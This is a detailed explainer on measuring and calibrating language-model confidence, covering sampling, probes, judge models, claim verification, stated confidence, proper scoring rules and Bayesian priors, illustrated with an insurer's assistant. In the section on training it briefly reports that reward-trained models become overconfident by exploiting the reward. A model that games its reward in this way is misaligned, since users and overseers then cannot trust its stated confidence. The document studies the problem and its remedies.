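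The second run took about 0.2 seconds with layer 32 and 0.13 with layer 16. A larger constraint is that a probe needs access to the model's weights, and someone has to retrain it when the model changes. The probe's developers ran the comparison themselves, and outsiders can't repeat it because the bank's data are private. Alves and Vermeersch's probe did better, but on short answers that appear in a given passage. A probe can also learn to detect only the mistakes marked in its labels, so if the experts never marked an outdated amount as wrong, the probe would not learn to score it low.

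### Questions with several right answers, and questions that are unclear

All the signals so far come from the model, and ambiguity can distort them in two opposite ways. To separate these effects, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, so the model should ask what the user means.

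When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned them all spreads its samples across them. Suppose a customer asks for one document that would prove ownership of a stolen bicycle, and the insurer accepts five. The model might give each a probability of 0.2, so a correct answer would score only 0.2. The semantic entropy would be about ln 5, or 1.61, twice that of the burst-pipe example, where at least three of the ten answers were wrong.

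Unclear questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and consistently answered a single reading of the question, so their answers looked more certain than wrong answers to clear questions. If a customer with both a household policy and a separate bicycle policy asks whether "my bike" is covered, all ten samples may assume the household policy. The common warning that ambiguous questions look uncertain is therefore only partly right. Misplaced certainty is more expensive for the insurer than misplaced doubt, because an uncaught error costs far more than an unnecessary review.

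On the scale from 0 to 1, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and unclear questions. Scores for the product of the token probabilities fell by similar amounts, and those for stated confidence fell furthest on questions with several right answers, from 0.61 to 0.26. The study did not test reasoning models, which may be more likely to ask for clarification.

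Tomov and colleagues are more pessimistic about questions with several right answers (they exclude unclear questions). On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on trivia questions with one right answer, but 0.52–0.67 on two sets that include questions with several. Scores for probes fell from 0.65–0.80 to 0.56–0.65. Comparing the answers of three different models did no better.

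These figures measure something other than correctness, however. Tomov and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how often each right answer should appear, and then measured how far the model's own spread of answers, p, was from this reference spread, p*:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p)

When a question asks for one component of the "fire triangle", the reference distribution is 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that always answers "oxygen" is far from this distribution but always correct. The insurer wants to know whether the answer is right, so the smaller drop that Goloburda and colleagues found is the better guide.

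Their mathematical argument matters more for the choice of signal. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen. If the reference is also an even split, the distance is 0 and the model has nothing left to learn. If only one of the three is right, the distance is ln 3, or 1.10, and the model is guessing. The model's answers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only their spread can distinguish knowledge from guessing. This is much less of a problem when there is a single right answer, because a wide spread then means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability.

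The missing information has to come from elsewhere. An insurer could require a policy number before the assistant answers, which removes many unclear questions. When a question has several acceptable answers, the insurer could ask the model for the complete list, so that good samples agree, or check the answer against the policy.

### Checking the answer against documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and put the passages they find in the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A separate model can estimate whether those passages support the answer. This check needs only the text and adds just one call to a fairly small model.

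Huang and colleagues tried such a checker, made by the company Vectara, on the bank's answers. Its ROC-AUC was 0.59, or 0.63 after further training, which was worse than the token probabilities. They were comparing it with their own probe, and a general-purpose checker may do poorly on a bank's internal procedures. It would probably do better on shorter answers and plainer documents.

A document check also passes an answer that follows the wrong passage. This is a real risk because the bank's search put the right passage first only 54% of the time and among the first ten 84% of the time. The insurer's assistant could accurately quote the contents policy to a customer who is asking about the building. The system therefore needs a separate check that the passage applies to this customer and is still in force.

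### A second model as judge

A developer can also ask another model whether the answer is right. This needs no labelled data to start, and the judge can assess answers that no database covers. In the chemistry tests, Polat and colleagues used a leading reasoning model without tools as the judge. It caught 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. It raised by far the fewest false alarms of the four detectors they compared.

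Judges can be much less reliable on harder material. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The best judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, picked the correct answer 77% of the time, with an ECE of 0.12. GPT-4o picked it 50% of the time, with an ECE of 0.39, so it was usually very confident in verdicts that were no better than chance.

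Measuring GPT-4o's confidence differently did not help. Its ECE was 0.47 with agreement among ten verdicts and 0.45 with token probabilities. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025 and current ones are probably more accurate, but a judge's "95% sure" is still a raw score that needs recalibration.

Polat and colleagues point out that a judge can also make the errors it is supposed to catch. If the judge and the answering model learned the same misconception from similar training data, the judge will approve the wrong answer. Choosing a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, and giving it the relevant documents should help more.

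### Scoring the fields of a structured output

Insurers often use models to turn a document into a form with named fields, such as the claim number, date and estimated damage. Developers call this form a *structured output*. Even a low error rate per field adds up across a form. In Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of the fields correctly when extracting 56 types of personal information, but only 46% of its forms were completely right. A reviewer needs to know which forms to open and which fields to check.

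The CONSTRUCT method sends the document and the finished form to a checking model five times, with different instructions. Some calls score the whole form and others score each field. Others list the suspicious fields, then score the form, and each listed field gets 0.1 while the rest get 0.9. CONSTRUCT runs the calls in parallel and averages their scores to get the final scores.

CONSTRUCT combines field scores into a score for the form using the harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. In an invoice example, the vendor scores 0.99, the date 0.03 (the model had written 31 February), the amount 0.16 and the currency 0.98. The ordinary average is 0.54, which suggests a form of middling quality. The harmonic mean is 0.10, which better reflects that one wrong field makes the form wrong. CONSTRUCT averages this kind of figure with the scores for the whole form.

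CONSTRUCT separated right forms from wrong ones better than the average token probability or a single judge did, for all five models and all four sets of documents. The checking model, GPT-4.1-mini, is smaller and cheaper than most of the models it checked. Both authors work at Cleanlab, which develops CONSTRUCT, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also built the four test sets, but they have published the code and data, so others can check the result. They tested only discrimination, so the scores still need recalibration.

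### Verifying claims one by one

The strictest check extracts individual claims from an answer and looks each one up. Polat and colleagues built a verifier that does this for chemistry and materials science. It finds statements such as "the formula of ampicillin is …". The verifier first runs the easiest test, whether the formula is well formed, and then compares the value with public databases such as PubChem. The trust score is the share of checked claims that pass.

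On the same 958 items, this trust score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence, which averaged 0.87 although 83% of the claims were correct. After recalibration, the trust score's ECE was 0.060 on a separate set of 484 items. The trust score also separates correct claims from incorrect ones to some extent. After recalibration, its Brier score on those 484 items was 0.111, compared with 0.154 for always predicting their 81% accuracy.

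A lookup also returns the right value, which none of the other signals can do. When Polat and colleagues gave that value to the model and asked it to try again, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. They also used disagreement among samples to find errors in formation energies that the verifier had missed. This caught far more errors but did not improve accuracy, because the model replaced one wrong value with another.

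The verifier's weaknesses lie in what it can extract and what it compares:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts that the software couldn't read.
- For one electronic property, the database held calculated values and the models gave measured ones. Of 116 apparent errors, 107 were correct answers.
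- In 52 tasks that used a formula or an energy to work out something else, the verifier mostly flagged side remarks. Final accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a change within the noise, and rose to 90% only when the verifier also checked the final result.

For the insurer, a verifier could look up the customer's policy, confirm that it is active and compare the quoted limit with the contract database. This would catch the outdated amount even when ten samples agree on it. It would not settle whether a house half let to a lodger still counts as occupied, because no database holds the answer. A verifier therefore works best for routine questions, while unusual ones probably need a judge that is given the policy wording, or a person.

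### Comparing the options

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities, which many reasoning models do not return | Almost none | Familiar misconceptions and outdated documents; long answers with no clear answer span |
| Repeated samples | Text only | Five to ten more answers, plus grouping by meaning | Errors that every sample repeats; unclear questions that the model reads in only one way |
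| Probe on internal states | Model weights | A second run of the model, labelled answers, and retraining for each new model | Kinds of error missing from the labels |
| Comparison with documents | Text and the retrieved passages | One call to a small model | Wrong or outdated passages |
| Second model as judge | Text only | One to five calls to another model | Misconceptions that both models share |
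| Claim verification | Text and a reliable database | Building the extraction software, then cheap lookups | Claims that the software cannot extract or the database does not cover |

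## Asking the model how sure it is, and training it to answer well

The cheapest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. The insurer could add one line to the assistant's instructions, asking for a number from 0 to 100 with every answer. This needs only text access and a few extra tokens. The unadjusted number is usually a poor guide, though, largely because of how developers train models.

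### Ways to ask

In most tests, the model gives its confidence as a number along with its answer. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models return the letter of a multiple-choice answer with a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. They scored refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25%. Leaving these out would have inflated the scores of the models that refuse hard questions most often.

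A developer can also ask afterwards, in a second request that shows the model its own answer. The extra call may add little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models compute their confidence automatically while they write the answer, and that a later question retrieves it. Asking several times doesn't help much either. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write several separate analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidence scores. The gain was modest because the scores barely differed.

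Another method, from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The score is the probability of the token "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.72 and "false" 0.08, the score is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. The score can take any value from 0 to 1, so it doesn't bunch at round numbers, but the developer needs token probabilities to compute it. With text-only access, the developer gets only "true" or "false".

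Hedging words such as "probably" are the least precise option because they have no fixed numerical meaning. A developer who uses them should give the model a short list of phrases to choose from and measure how often answers with each phrase are right.

These methods all assess one answer in isolation. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) instead assess confidence for every possible label, which makes contradictions visible. If an assistant gives 80% to "covered" and 70% to "not covered", at least one number is wrong.

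### Overconfidence, round values and missing low scores

Reviewers at some academic conferences rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, which allows a direct comparison between models and people. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers. Human reviewers chose one of the two lowest levels in about 9% of reviews, but no model chose either level in more than 0.2%. DeepSeek-V3 chose level 4 in at least 99% of its reviews, so its ratings barely distinguished one review from another. Reviews have no answer key, so these results can't show that the models were wrong to be confident.

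Changing the prompt's wording also shifted the ratings, in different directions for different models. With a shorter prompt, GPT-5 chose level 3 in 27% of reviews instead of 3%, while a small Qwen model chose level 5 in 77% instead of 35%. A developer should settle the wording before collecting labelled answers, since a later change can make the old labels useless for recalibration.

Even on a scale that runs to 100, the numbers bunch together. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence in ConfidenceBench was nearly always close to 25 or between 80 and 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so if 600 of the insurer's 1,000 answers have a score of 95, the insurer can review all 600 or none of them.

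Larger and newer models are overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions with buried evidence, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and only 9% had one below 50. If the insurer's errors followed that pattern and the insurer sent out every answer at 80 or above, 72 of its 100 daily errors would reach customers. Those errors would cost 2,880 euros, not counting any review costs, which is more than the 2,300 euros for reviewing every unusual question.

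Recalibration can correct overconfidence if the model's confidence scores rank its answers well, but the evidence on ranking is mixed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then tried to resolve the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, so they were useful for predicting which conjectures it would settle.

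*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found stated confidence much less informative in a task about guessing the age of a text's author. For five of six frontier models, it carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely between models, so the number mainly indicated which model had answered. The task is unusual, and the models may have had little evidence to use. An insurer can't assume that stated confidence will work as well on its own questions as it did on the conjectures, so it has to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones on its own labelled answers.

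### Calibration figures for models of 2026

The most widely reported figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. The model states a confidence with each answer, and the exam's calibration error compares those numbers with the results. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs that borrows the measure, gives the formula:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

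Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. The RMS error squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. If half the answers are in bins with a gap of 0.1 and half are in bins with a gap of 0.5, the ECE is 0.30 and the RMS error is 0.36. The choice of bins also affects the result, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

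The wiki entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI, one of the exam's two creators, published on 18 February 2026. The last column below is a simple arithmetic estimate of what the calibration error would be if the model claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
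| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 94 |

The first three models have similar calibration errors. But Gemini's is only 4 points lower than it would be if the model always claimed 100% confidence, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are about 20 points lower. On this exam, a model's calibration error may fall mostly because it gets more questions right.

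Wrong answer keys account for part of the calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam and ran each question five times with the official prompt and each developer's recommended settings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%. Its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 overall and from 74 to 45 on the subset with revised questions, though both corrected figures are still very high.

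Overconfidence is worst on an exam this hard, and models look better on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculation, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times at a temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

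Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.143, so the model's stated confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear how far this carries over to the insurer's questions, because the difficult ones are harder to spot than an obviously unanswerable question about a kiosk in Madrid. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared the models with a human, who scored 0.105, but this was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

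Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam it was almost certainly overconfident, given how few answers it got right. The same model's confidence scores can therefore need raising on some questions and lowering on others, and the insurer can't learn which from any published figure. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

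### How training changes calibration

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026) that traces overconfidence to the later stages of training. Imitating text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while the common reward-based methods lead to overconfidence because models exploit the reward. Matta and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report similarly found worse calibration after preference training, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward.

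Preference training damages some confidence signals more than others. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained this way was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Evidence also suggests that a model's internal states contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar in which the internal pattern associated with being right was unrelated to the one associated with stating high confidence. If that holds generally, a probe of a model's internal states could find errors that its stated confidence does not reveal.

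Developers of reasoning models often use a simpler reward, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward favours guessing, like the test grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, and does not depend on stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and then asked it for its confidence. It was right 63% of the time on the kind of question used in training, with an ECE of 0.37, and 54% of the time on six other sets of questions, with an ECE of 0.46. In both cases the ECE equals the share of wrong answers and the ROC-AUC was 0.50, so the model must have claimed almost complete certainty almost every time.

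Longer reasoning has no consistent effect on how well a model judges its own confidence. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was about the same (0.121) at high effort. Damani and colleagues cite one study in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident, and others in which reflecting on the answer improved calibration.

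### Why a squared penalty rewards the truth

If the problem arose because training ignored confidence, the obvious remedy is to reward accurate confidence. The reward has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The squared penalty used in the Brier score is one example.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise, the penalty is q². The expected penalty is:

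p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's choice of q affects only the first term, (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For an unusual insurance question with p = 0.45, stating 0.45 gives an expected penalty of 0.2475, and stating 0.95 gives 0.4975.

Using the plain distance between the stated number and the outcome as the penalty would fail this test. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so training would push the model to exaggerate.

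Rewarding calibration alone creates another problem. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Taking the expectation with the formula above gives p² − (q − p)². The best q is still p, and the reward is then p², which rises with p. So the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

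The combination doesn't work with every proper rule. The logarithmic rule penalises a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). Under this rule, the truthful answer to the unusual question would have an expected reward of 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score higher, at 0. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

### Training with the new reward

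Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions no longer had enough evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score, in that order.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | ROC-AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | ROC-AUC |
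|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved a great deal with almost no loss of accuracy. The new reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained on the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

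The gain in discrimination is less impressive. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the conventionally trained model's answer had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, slightly better than the specially trained confidence. The token probability's ECE was 0.36, but recalibration could correct much of that. A developer with token probabilities and labelled answers could get a comparable confidence score on familiar questions without retraining the model. On unfamiliar questions, the new reward has a clear advantage, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 against 0.60.

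Results on mathematics were also mixed. The new reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier matched that ECE and ranked the answers better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. Showing the model worked examples of uncertainty analysis before applying the reward let it rank answers as well as the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, compared with 51% without the examples.

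An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. On those questions, the trained model's confidence scores for mutually exclusive answers often summed to more than 1. Damani and colleagues used a single small model from 2024. On HotpotQA they graded answers by exact text matching, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match the reference answer.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites other work with the same goal, including ConfTuner (2025), which trains models to express their confidence in words, and a 2026 paper on restoring calibration in models that learn from right-or-wrong rewards. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. It reports a negative result for the preregistered method and success with a modified one.

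### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Good calibration after training could mean that a model has learned to recognise its errors, or that it has learned something easier that usually goes along with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tried to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering and without written reasoning. The training used a squared-error loss, which, as derived above, rewards a model for reporting its true probability of being right.

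They compared each prediction with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's choice and M is the number of options. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

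Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on topics held out from training was 0.73. (Some of the change may come from the format, because the trained models gave their prediction through a probe instead of in words.)

The average combines different results for arithmetic and medicine. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test covered separate specialities, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model reliably chose the same wrong option for many medical questions, so its accuracy on them was close to zero, yet these answers got high confidence scores. None of its medical predictions fell below 25%, the level of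 chance.

The difference seems to come from how similar the test questions are to the training questions. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but consistency on science or medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions shifted steadily from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. Models also learned to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

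Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. On this view, consistency is the best general clue to whether an answer is right, while the model learns how accurate it is on familiar topics from seeing how it did on similar questions. This fits the results of Damani and colleagues, whose model was very well calibrated on the training task and much less so elsewhere. Those results are only suggestive here, because the model reasoned at length and judged its answer after giving it. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

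A trained score is more likely to catch the assistant's consistent errors if the insurer's labelled answers already include errors of the same kind. If the assistant always quotes last year's limit for burst pipes, and handlers have marked many such answers as wrong, training can teach the model to give them a low score even though the answer never changes. If the insurer then launches a pet policy and the assistant misreads its waiting period the same way every time, the trained score will probably be high, because it can only be based on the answer's consistency. Repeated samples would contain the same mistake, so catching it takes an outside check or a claims handler.

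## Setting the prior: how often answers of this kind are right

An error that the assistant repeats every time, such as misreading the pet policy's waiting period, still shows up in its past answers. Claims handlers who check a few dozen answers about waiting periods will find that most were wrong. That record sets the prior for the next answer of the same kind, and it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. Bayes' rule combines the prior with evidence about the particular answer.

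### Three meanings of "prior confidence"

Researchers use "prior confidence" for three different quantities.

- The base rate is the share of correct answers among past answers to the same kind of question. This is the prior that Bayes' rule needs here.
- A model's belief about its own accuracy is how well it expects to do before it sees any evidence, such as a document or a tool's output. This belief matters most for agents, which may have to decide for themselves when to hand over a task.
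- Confidence stated before answering is a number that the model gives for one specific question before it attempts an answer.

To get the last of these, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) shows the model a problem, tells it not to solve it, and asks how likely it is to succeed, from 0 to 100%. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish this number from the confidence that a model states after answering:

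before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

The confidence score given before answering covers every answer the model might produce, while the later score covers only the answer it did produce. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the share of several attempts at the question that succeeded for the earlier score, and whether this particular attempt succeeded for the later one. Swapping these targets raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the ECE on one set of difficult science questions rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

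Seeing the answer usually helps a model judge it, but often not by much. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, on 1,800 samples per subject. Confidence stated after answering was better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest amount, with the largest gain in mathematics.

Confidence stated before answering can also be little more than a base rate. One method that Finlay and colleagues tested trained the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before solving mathematics problems. The ECE was an excellent 0.023, but the ROC-AUC was 0.508, so the model was probably giving almost every problem the same number. A developer could get that number by counting correct answers. The insurer can still collect confidence before the model answers, but should treat it as a raw score to test on labelled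 answers. Yax and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar subjects, such predictions can follow the model's consistency instead of its accuracy, even after training.

### Updating the prior with evidence

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The insurer's prior of 0.95 for routine questions is odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and its prior of 0.45 for unusual ones is odds of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. If E is a piece of evidence about an answer, Bayes' rule gives:

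P(correct | E) = P(E | correct) × P(correct) / P(E)

P(wrong | E) = P(E | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is hard to measure:

P(correct | E) / P(wrong | E) = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [P(E | correct) / P(E | wrong)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

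Suppose the insurer samples several answers to each question and finds that the samples agree for 94% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.40 = 2.35. The samples disagree for the other 6% and 60%, so disagreement has a ratio of 0.06/0.60 = 0.1. Disagreement is the stronger evidence, because it divides the odds that an answer is correct by ten, while agreement slightly more than doubles them.

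| Kind of question | Samples | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior | Answers a day | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Agree | 19 | 2.35 | 44.65 | 0.978 | 822 | 804 |
| Routine | Disagree | 19 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.655 | 78 | 51 |
| Unusual | Agree | 0.82 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 0.658 | 64 | 42 |
| Unusual | Disagree | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 36 | 3 |

The last two columns give counts that confirm the posteriors. Of 100 unusual answers, 45 are correct and 55 are wrong. The samples agree with 94% of the correct ones (about 42) and 40% of the wrong ones (22), so about 42 of the 64 answers with agreeing samples are correct. A routine answer with disagreeing samples and an unusual answer with agreeing samples have almost the same score, about 0.66, although someone who looked only at the samples would trust the unusual answer far more.

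The table assumes the same likelihood ratio for both kinds of question, which may not be true. Wrong answers to unusual questions might often come from one misreading of the policy that every sample repeats. If the samples agreed for 70% of wrong answers to unusual questions instead of 40%, the ratio would fall to 1.34 and the posterior for an unusual answer with agreeing samples would be 0.52. The insurer should therefore measure the ratio separately for each kind of question once it has enough labels.

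Probabilities like these have to be estimated from counts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies the same odds formula to estimate whether a model's correct answer rests on a well-connected belief, using the model's answers to neighbouring questions as evidence. The exact probabilities can't be observed, so the paper uses frequencies of correct answers instead.

In practice, the prior and the evidence also provide different information. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a small separate model to predict whether another model's answer is correct. Its ROC-AUC was 0.88, against 0.65 for stated confidence. Hiding the question from it left most of the signal intact, although the question did contribute. On 397 test questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, it still ranked the correct ones higher. A prior cannot do this because it is the same for every answer to a question.

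### Using one prior for every question

An insurer that doesn't sort its questions would use the aggregate accuracy of 0.90, or odds of 9, as the prior. Every answer with agreeing samples would then have posterior odds of 9 × 2.35 = 21.15 and a score of 0.955, and every answer with disagreeing samples would score 0.474.

These scores are correct on average. The samples agree for 886 answers a day, and 846 of those (95.5%) are correct. But only 65.8% of the 64 unusual answers among them are correct, so they contain 22 errors, where the score implies about 3. The score is slightly too low for the 822 routine answers, because 97.8% of them are correct.

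A calibration check over all answers would not reveal the problem, because the two errors cancel out. The next section describes how to test each group separately, and the section on thresholds calculates the loss from using the pooled prior.

### Choosing the class

The insurer could have sorted questions by something other than whether they were routine or unusual. The question about a burst pipe in an empty house that is half let to a lodger could be grouped with questions about water damage, empty houses or lodgers. The assistant's accuracy may differ between these groups, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group's accuracy to use as the prior. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

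*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Comparing cancer treatments requires knowing which "line of therapy", or stage of treatment, a patient was on, so whenever the drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has started. GPT-5-mini made this decision for 780 changes of treatment, and the researchers compared its decisions with those of clinicians.

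| Change of treatment | Number | Model errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 780 | 56 | 7.2% |
| All switches to other drugs | 587 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Switches to a different drug class | 488 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Switches to high-dose melphalan and a transplant | 37 | 7 | 18.9% |
| Repeats of one common two-drug combination | 17 | 8 | 47.1% |

A single prior for all switches would be 97.8%. That is a little too low for ordinary switches and much too high for transplants, where 81% of the model's decisions were right. Transplants are difficult because the decision depends on whether the clinicians had planned the transplant from the start or gave it after a relapse, and this information is often missing from the records. Repeated combinations are difficult for a similar reason, since a treatment that stops and then restarts unchanged could be a continuation after a break or a new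 attempt after the disease progressed.

Narrower classes contain fewer labels, which can make their error rates too uncertain to use. One class in the same study has only two changes of treatment, one of them an error, and a 50% error rate based on two cases is close to worthless. Oni and colleagues therefore split a pattern further only when the reviewed cases supported the split with a *Bayes factor* of at least 3. This factor is how many times more probable the labels are if the two subgroups have different error rates than if they share one.

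The insurer could use the same rule to decide whether burst-pipe questions about empty houses need their own prior. Suppose handlers have checked ten answers about occupied houses and ten about empty ones. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, a particular sequence of n labels, s of them "correct", has probability 1/((n + 1) × C(n, s)), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n.

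If 8 answers about occupied houses and 3 about empty houses are correct, the Bayes factor is:

(21 × C(20, 11)) / (11 × C(10, 8) × 11 × C(10, 3)) = 3,527,160 / 653,400 = 5.4

The factor is above 3, so the insurer should split the class. If the counts were 7 and 4, it would be only 1.2, and the insurer should keep one class until it has more labels.

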